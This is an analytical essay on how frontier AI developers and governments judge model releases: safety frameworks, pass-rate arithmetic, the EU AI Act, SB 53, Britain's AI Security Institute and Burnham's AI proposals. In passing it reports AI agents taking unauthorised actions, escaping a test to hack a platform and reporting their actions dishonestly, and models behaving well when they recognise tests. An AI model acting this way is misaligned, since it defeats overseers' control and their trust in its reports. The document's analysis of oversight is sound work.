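The last step is to check whether earlier decisions still look right. In its reports, Anthropic must reconsider some decisions to use new models inside the company, in light of what it has learned since. Incidents can also force a review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

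Outsiders still find it hard to tell how well companies follow their own rules. METR's comparison covers what developers promise, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that leaves out important information and covers a model past the automated research threshold. These reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can act before they do. Their criticism may come too late for that decision, though it could improve the next one.

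### Risk compared with what rivals do

The largest recent change in these frameworks concerns competitors. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

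Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in 2025. According to Fortune, it had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

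But every company can use this argument at once. If five developers have similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little danger because the other four exist. All five models then reach the public. In 2025, researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, raised concerns about letting companies weaken their safeguards because of competitors' releases.

Anthropic's reasoning also conflicts somewhat with its chief executive's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to attract the same employees and customers. If so, a company that holds back a model on its own may achieve more than the new policy assumes. But rivals may well copy a cheap safeguard without copying an expensive delay.

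Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, this condition will seldom apply. It may matter more that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This gives the trustees something close to a veto, which they otherwise lack. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the board can change it after consulting the trust.

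In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI said it was better to be honest about these limits than to retain promises that Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI valued the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What work on decisions can add

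These frameworks only partly include several practices used by people who try to improve decisions. Two of these are stating probabilities as numbers and setting, before anyone knows the test results, a risk tolerance, which is the highest chance of a given harm that the company will accept. A numerical limit, such as "no more than a 1 percent chance", prevents the company from stretching the word "acceptable" to fit the results.

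Numerical risk estimates can also give false confidence, especially for events that have never happened. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the figure down, and a written estimate lets others find its weakest assumption.

Structured dissent makes disagreement part of the procedure, so that it doesn't depend on someone's courage. Each reviewer might write down a probability before the group meets, so that the most senior person's opinion doesn't influence the others. The company might also assign someone to argue against the release. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to the board is a good example. Its August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude may well find mistakes that people miss, but its reassurance is weak evidence that it is safe itself.

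Companies can also separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. Banks and other large firms often call this the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who build and sell a product, who are responsible for controlling its risks. The second is a separate risk team that sets rules and challenges the first line's judgement. The third is the internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board.

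Researchers rushing to finish an AI model should not be the only people who judge whether it is safe. They know it best, but their bonuses and reputations may depend on the launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does much of what a risk team would do, but also shares the release decision with the chief executive. An officer who approves a launch has a reason to defend it later, although one with no say in the decision would be easier to ignore. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict of interest by letting staff report breaches of its scaling policy to someone other than the officer, and by involving a board member when the complaint is about the officer.

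GovAI is one example of outside help with safety frameworks and release decisions. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI increased its research staff from 11 to 17 that year and set up two teams to work on these issues. The risk management team, led by Jonas Freund, studies how companies should run their safety frameworks, including how outsiders could check that companies follow them. The threat modelling team, started by Luca Righetti and now led by John Halstead, estimates how AI could contribute to specific disasters. AI companies have also asked GovAI for advice when writing their safety policies.

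In his work on bioterrorism, Righetti turned a test result into a figure that a board could use. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

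In another study, GovAI found that AI models had already reached levels of biological ability experts had not expected until after 2030. If a company waits until a danger looks close before setting its risk tolerance, the danger may therefore already be present.

### Why "passed" is not enough

An invented example shows what a board does not learn when managers report only that a model has passed its safety test. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that the test misses 20 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones.

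Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test catches 80 of the dangerous models and lets 20 through. It flags 45 of the safe models and passes the other 855. So 875 models pass, and 20 of them are dangerous:

20 ÷ 875 = 2.3 percent

A pass reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 to 2.3 percent. The board should still hold the model back if a dangerous model would do more than about 44 times as much harm as the release would do good. If the company releases ten such models in a year, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 21 percent.

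The same word can also describe very different situations:

| What happened | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It passed the test | 2.3% |
| It passed, but 30% of new models are dangerous | 8.3% |
| It passed, but the test misses half of dangerous models | 5.5% |
| It passed two tests with unrelated errors | 0.5% |
| It failed, then passed a repeat of the test | 27% |

The last row assumes that the staff changed nothing important between the two attempts and that luck on one attempt does not affect the other. A model that fails has a 64 percent chance of being dangerous, and a lucky pass on the second attempt does not cancel the evidence from the first. If managers report only the final pass, the directors will think the risk is less than a tenth of what it is. An auditor should therefore find out how many times the staff ran a test and what they changed between runs.

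A second test helps a lot only if its errors differ from those of the first. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may pass both for that reason. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the true rate of missed dangers could be much higher than the measured rate.

A real company does not know any of these figures exactly, but it can give the board a range and explain which assumption affects it most. Suppose the directors decided in advance to accept no more than a 1 percent chance that a released model is dangerous. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, the test would have to miss no more than about 9 percent of the dangerous ones, rather than 20 percent. The board could then ask for a better test, which is clearer than asking managers to be careful.

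### A cancelled release and a dispute among staff

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised and whether it reported its actions honestly, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

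This is good evidence that a test can stop a commercially important launch at OpenAI, at least when a later model can replace the withheld one. (OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.) Outsiders can learn less from it about the quality of the standard. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly concern dangerous abilities, whereas this model fell short in its behavior, so outsiders can't easily check how strict the standard was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. A comparison with the previous model also has a weakness, because a new model can be better and still be unsafe.

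In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article, which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

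OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

Two dozen sources cannot show what most employees think, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. They do suggest that the companies' internal channels had not settled the question. Before each major decision, a company could ask its technical staff for anonymous estimates of the risk and give the board the whole range. Directors would then know how many people were worried without having to learn it from the press.

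Anthropic's reply also points to risks that a release decision doesn't cover. A model can sabotage research or help build its successor while only employees use it, and thieves can steal it before release. A company therefore has to decide whether to train a model, whether to use it internally and whether to sell it. Current frameworks partly cover internal use. Google, for example, requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses of models that reach its thresholds for AI research, but it requires safeguards against misuse only when outsiders get access.

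Less than a week after the Axios report, Anthropic announced changes at these earlier stages. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable.

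The delay is a significant sacrifice when rivals are only a few months behind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work. But a six-week delay doesn't specify how safe the model must be before release. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. That decision would be easier to judge if Anthropic published its criteria in advance. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for significantly more powerful models.

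Anthropic may follow with a broader policy. As of October, it planned to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Some steps in this process are now legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CeSIA's *National Governance* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

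The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. It also agrees to divide responsibility between people who manage the risks, people who support and monitor that work, and people who provide independent assurance, which is close to the three lines of defence. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

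California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't define when a model is too dangerous to release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies that raise tens of billions, so publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more than the fine.

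SB 53 can make a company's promise legally binding, but only if the promise is in the framework that the law covers. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise explained that its *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how its practices match the law, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go further. The companies may therefore be able to drop some of their strongest promises without breaking SB 53.

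The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that misses the deadline breaks no law, though it may annoy a government that has other ways to put pressure on it.

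These commitments could give the companies something like the second and third lines of defence. How much they help will depend on what the auditors can see, whom the auditors report to and whether the safety teams can delay a launch. At first, the auditors may have no common standard to check against, because the companies are supposed to have hired them a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

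Amodei wants Congress to go further and require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, with evaluators who have the same access as employees. He also wants limits on how quickly companies can use AI to build more capable AI. According to Nolan, the assessments would also cover training runs for models that a company uses only internally. Such a law would partly solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its promise, because American rivals would have to follow the same rules.

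## AI safety institutes and AI policy offices

The law Amodei wants would require public officials who can judge a company's evidence for themselves. Several governments already employ such people. Britain and the United States have institutes that test models and advise their governments, the European Union has an office that enforces rules, and the United Nations has a scientific panel and a regular forum. These bodies differ most in what they can do when they find a problem.

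### What each body may do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes its role as understanding what frontier models can do and revealing risks before they reach the public. AISI concentrates on risks that could cause severe, widespread harm and threaten national security, including cyberattacks, misuse of advanced science, other crime, and AI systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

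Bloomberg considers AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The latest Budget put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will probably get more money as a result, though only part of the £500 million can go to it.

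AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. If its testers find a danger, they can warn the company, tell ministers or publish what they found, but they cannot block or delay the release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in much the same position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI writes voluntary guidelines and tests models with the developers' consent. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews of their models before release.

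CAISI cannot block a model, but the government it works for has already barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. A warning from CAISI could therefore have serious consequences if the White House acted on it.

The EU's AI Office can draw on the legal powers of the European Commission, to which it belongs. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies that refuse. A panel of independent experts can also send the office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an inquiry.

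The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on subjects other than the safety of frontier models, such as promoting innovation. It does not approve models in advance. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will fall under the AI Act's strictest rules. The Act presumes that these rules apply when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The notice often gives officials some warning, but they may still be studying a model when the public starts using it. Their orders apply only to the European market.

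In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that deal only with non-military AI and have no right to examine companies' models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and report every year without prescribing policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

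| Body | Main task | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test and advise | With the developer's consent | None |
| US CAISI | Test, advise and write voluntary standards | With the developer's consent | None, though the White House can restrict models |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act | Legal right to demand it | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
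| UN scientific panel | Assess research | No right of access | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together | No right of access | None |

### A return to government

Like the field's first advisers, those who work with these bodies advise officials who answer to elected politicians, rather than company managers who answer to investors. But these bodies deal only with AI, so their remit is much narrower than that of a cabinet office or a parliament.

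AISI staff also need different help from general civil servants, who may learn a lot from a two-hour briefing on how AI models work. An AISI researcher probably knows that material already. Outsiders are more likely to be useful on procedure. They might help an institute decide which test results should reach a minister within a day, how to express uncertainty to someone who has never trained a model, or what risk to accept in its own experiments.

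AISI faced the last of these questions in 2026. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what a criminal could get the models to do. In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

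AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. It handled the mistake well, and better than companies usually do. The original decision looks less good. Testers who study dangerous behaviour have to give it some room to occur, but they can agree beforehand how much room to give and whether the same test could run on a closed network.

The new bodies also depend on the companies for access. AISI can test the most advanced American models only if their developers, and in practice the American government, allow it. Ministries handling older risks can gather data themselves, for example by measuring their country's rivers to assess flood risk.

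### How AISI lost its early access and got it back

In September 2026, Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time AISI had missed Anthropic's pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future.

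Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". By then, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). News about Mythos 5.1 came out more than two weeks before news of the request, so it is unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's first refusal.

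*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on reporting by the *Telegraph*, said the US had changed its position in October and developers could again share models with AISI before release without trouble from the administration. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for this. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

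Narayan's caution is justified. AISI lost its early access without any change in British law or any failure in its own work, and regained it through diplomacy. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test every frontier model sold in Britain. This would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the White House told the company not to comply. A developer facing conflicting demands could delay the model's release in Britain.

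Governments also need to know much that they cannot learn from access to finished models. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research inside a company, they need evidence about how the company's researchers work, which testers cannot get from the model alone. METR recently studied this at Anthropic's request. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two and, with substantial uncertainty, attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. That reason may be genuine, but officials need the same evidence to check METR's estimate.

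### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is making development faster (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. One possibility they mentioned was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement.

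The directors concluded that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also told Burnham that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

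AISI supported the warning partly with its own measurements of hacking ability. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, tasks get about 5.3 times longer with a doubling time of five months, compared with about 2.8 times longer with eight months.

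This is strong evidence that AI's progress at hacking is speeding up. It is weaker evidence for the letter's main conclusion, which is about the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of oversight. AISI would also need to know how quickly those methods are improving, and nobody has an equally simple measure of that.

### From the letter to the committee room

The next day Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, asked how the government would deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. In reply, Burnham read out two passages from the letter and promised to publish it that afternoon.

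Burnham kept the directors' caveats, including the opening words of the second passage he read aloud, "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". His own comments were firmer. He told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", and his office wrote in its announcement that the world was near a "dangerous tipping point". The Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed the "recent months" remark to the letter, but in the transcript it is Burnham's own comment, made between the two quotations.

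So within a day, newspaper readers had a more confident version of the warning than AISI's directors gave in the passages Burnham read. As with the intelligence on Iraq, stating a probability might have made the warning harder to overstate. In the two passages, "could" might mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. AISI could also have said which measurements would make it raise or lower its estimate.

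Burnham also mentioned that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the week before. These attacks make AI seem more urgent, but they mostly involve criminals or hostile states using AI, which is a different problem from AI that nobody can control. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

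### What Burnham proposed

Burnham wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
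- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The AI Security Institute (AISI) will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent tests of their models. AISI had already begun to work more closely with other governments, announcing an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June.

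The Cabinet committee may be the most useful of these steps, though it attracted less attention than the compact. Previously, a worrying test result might have concerned the ministers for technology, defence, health and policing without any of them being clearly responsible for it. AISI can now take such a result to a committee chaired by the prime minister, which could decide quickly. How well this works will depend on how often the committee meets and who prepares its papers.

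### What remains undecided

A company can't yet tell from the principles what it must stop doing. "Humans must always retain control" could rule out letting an AI system design its successor unsupervised, or merely require someone to approve the result. Burnham also hasn't settled who would check compliance, what would happen to a company or country that broke the rules, or whether the compact would be binding.

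The timetable is another difficulty. Burnham hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but has acknowledged that governments may have to act earlier. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can manage keeps doubling every five months, that length will have grown about fivefold by the summit.

Britain has no date for its own AI law either. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would let ministers add some requirements, but Burnham accepted that it does not cover the wider problems.

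One reason to wait for the G20 before making national rules is that most frontier developers are American, and a British law might achieve little if they could avoid it by leaving Britain. But national rules can give other countries something to copy, and waiting lets the G20's least willing members determine how quickly rules are adopted.

### How much the letter changed

The letter clearly influenced what Burnham told Parliament. He quoted it, credited AISI and had the text published, which is much better evidence of influence than most advisers have.

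The policy predates the letter. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham was already planning to use the G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that around the same time he argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. He also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, the day before the letter's date.

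The government is unlikely to have devised four principles, a Cabinet committee and a plan for new standards in the day after the letter arrived. More likely, AISI had been advising Burnham's staff for some time, and the directors wrote down their conclusions so that he could use them in public. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice beforehand. If AISI had been advising his staff, it may have had more influence than the letter did by itself, but only people inside the government could say how much.

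AISI's warning seems to have changed what the government emphasised more than what it would require. On 20 November, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to a parliamentary committee that wanted a comprehensive AI law. Ten days later, Burnham spoke far more urgently about losing control of AI, but there was still no timetable for a bill.

### What outside groups contributed

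Several outside groups had been asking for similar things. The fact that a group called for a policy before it happened is weak evidence that the group influenced it, especially if many others called for it too. The evidence is stronger if the decision-maker named the group or adopted something that only the group had proposed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which now concentrates on AI and biosecurity, advised the British government in 2026 on loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This was also the biggest worry of AISI's directors. CLTR had been arguing since 2024 that Britain needed a system for reporting AI incidents, and rapid reporting is now part of Burnham's second principle.

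CLTR may well have helped to make these ideas familiar in Whitehall, and it plausibly contributed to the November announcement, but its contribution is undocumented. The chair of the Commons science committee also asked the government about incident reporting in September, in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident would probably have put reporting on the agenda without CLTR's help.

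Byrne told Burnham that the four principles "echo a lot of the principles" in a report that Byrne's committee had published about two weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with the report having influenced them, and a prime minister preparing to face committee chairs would have good reason to read their reports. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also asked for more transparency and stronger independent oversight in September, and when several committees recommend the same thing, it is hard for any of them to show that its own report made the difference.

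AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil society groups issued during the UN General Assembly in September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Two months later, Burnham warned about recursive self-improvement. Again, the timing alone doesn't show that the statement influenced him. Someone would need to show that it reached his advisers and changed their minds.

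The AI companies have a better-documented claim than any of these groups. Burnham told Byrne that his intervention drew on direct conversations with the leading laboratories, and that some people there thought governments needed to step in. He was right to ask the companies, because they know things that nobody else does, but this means the businesses he hopes to restrain helped persuade him and perhaps helped shape the kind of restraint he had in mind.

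The Simon Institute's recommendations for the UN's Global Digital Compact, scientific panel and Global Dialogue are on record, so its contribution is documented. Documenting its influence would require either a provision that appeared after the institute proposed it and that no government or other group had already requested, or a negotiator who says where the wording came from.

The effects of its training courses are even harder to trace. A diplomat who learned about computing power in a course may ask a better question in a closed meeting and never mention the course. A lack of evidence for the courses' effects is therefore only weak evidence that they had none. Funders still need to tell useful courses from useless ones, and the institute could help by asking diplomats, months after a course, what they had done differently because of it.

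### Whether informing is enough

Critics of bodies like AISI can argue that they only provide information, which people are free to ignore. A company can sell a model even if AISI objects, and a UN scientific panel can publish excellent reports for years without changing what companies do. Worse, a government may point to its institute as proof that it is dealing with AI and feel less need to pass a law. Testing by a respected public body could also make a product look safer than it is.

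Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation in Britain grow louder. AISI needs AI companies' goodwill to see their models, which gives it a reason to be careful about demanding rules they oppose.

Defenders can reply that companies do act on public testers' findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50 percent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also changed some of its protections against biological misuse after AISI's testers found ways around them.

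This is good evidence, because OpenAI itself described both the warning and the fix. But the company had a strong reason to repair a flaw that endangered its own customers, and the repair was cheap. Information alone is less likely to change a company's decision when the right response is to give up months of revenue. There is no comparable public case of a developer cancelling a major release because AISI or CAISI advised it to.

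The effect on ministers follows a similar pattern. AISI's warning helped produce a committee, a set of principles and a diplomatic campaign, all of which required fairly little of the government. By early December, none of them had obliged a company to do anything. They may still lead to binding rules, since laws usually begin with someone persuading a minister that there is a problem.

Legal power could make companies less open with an institute. A developer may show its failures to a friendly tester but pass everything through its lawyers once the tester can fine it. As an invented example, suppose a voluntary institute spots 80 percent of dangerous models and someone acts on 30 percent of its warnings, so it stops 24 percent of those models. An enforcement body that gets less candid help might spot only 50 percent, but if it can act on 90 percent of what it finds, it stops 45 percent.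 The voluntary institute would do better only if people acted on more than about 56 percent of its warnings.

Nobody has measured these rates for real institutes, but the example shows what an adviser could try to change. AISI is already good at finding problems, so the most valuable work there may be to agree beforehand with ministers and companies on what they will do about a serious finding. The AI Office can already demand action, but its power to withdraw a model is of little use if tests miss the danger. The most valuable work there may be to recruit and train enough people who can recognise a dangerous model. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of both today's tests and the way the United States governs new risks.

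Governments could also divide the work so that the people who test models can keep a cooperative relationship with developers, while a separate regulator decides when to intervene. AISI and a future British regulator could work this way, much as aviation accident investigators work separately from the authority that licenses airlines. Companies would still not be completely frank, because they would know that the regulator might see the results. But the testers could at least send their warnings to a regulator, which companies could not simply ignore.

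## What is lost when general work on government risk management stops

If neither the developer nor a regulator prevents an AI model from causing a disaster, officials who also deal with floods, power cuts and epidemics have to respond. Until 2026, the mission of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) included helping these officials prepare for extreme risks of every kind.

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) set out what CLTR wanted Britain to do after Covid-19. Toby Ord was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Mercer and Dannreuther ran CLTR. Much of their report concerned AI and biosecurity. They did not give nuclear war or climate change their own sections because policymakers already gave those dangers much more attention. But they wrote that "we do not know which extreme risk event will come next", so they wanted the government to manage all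 extreme risks better.

### How Britain scores its risks

A national risk assessment lets officials compare very different dangers. Britain's is the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The register's July 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

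For each risk, the department responsible describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which must be challenging but plausible. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. A chance below 0.2 percent scores 1, and a chance above 25 percent scores 5. Impact includes harm to people, the economy and essential services. A new pandemic currently scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

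This method underrates extreme risks. The reasonable worst case leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", so a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population might never get a score. The impact scale also stops at 5. Suppose one disaster has a 2 percent chance of killing 2,000 people, another has a 0.1 percent chance of killing 5 million, and both count as catastrophic. The first looks worse because it scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 1, even though the expected number of deaths is 40 for the first and 5,000 for the second.

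The time horizon also affects a risk's likelihood score. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has a chance of just under 0.2 percent over two years (a score of 1), 0.5 percent over five (a score of 2) and 2 percent over twenty (a score of 3). A longer horizon raises the chance of every steady risk, so it may not change their order much. It helps more with growing dangers, such as a technology that nobody can misuse today but many people could in ten years.

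Officials have sometimes added a danger to the assessment only after it happened. They added volcanic ash in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland sent ash towards Britain in 2010 and 2011. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, pointed out that evidence from the 1700s had already suggested such an event was highly probable.

### What CLTR proposed and what Britain adopted

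Ord wanted the government to copy the three lines of defence that banks use. In the first line, eight small units inside departments would each be responsible for a group of extreme risks. The second would be a chief risk officer with the power to assign a risk to a minister and check the minister's plan. The third would be an independent institute of 13 people that would audit the government's work. He estimated the total cost at £8.26 million a year, about half of which the chief risk officer would spend on initial changes.

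He complained that nobody was responsible for checking whether departments' plans were any good. A health ministry that underestimates a disease will probably also write a weak plan for it, and may not notice either mistake.

The government adopted parts of the programme, mostly in weaker forms:

| Proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
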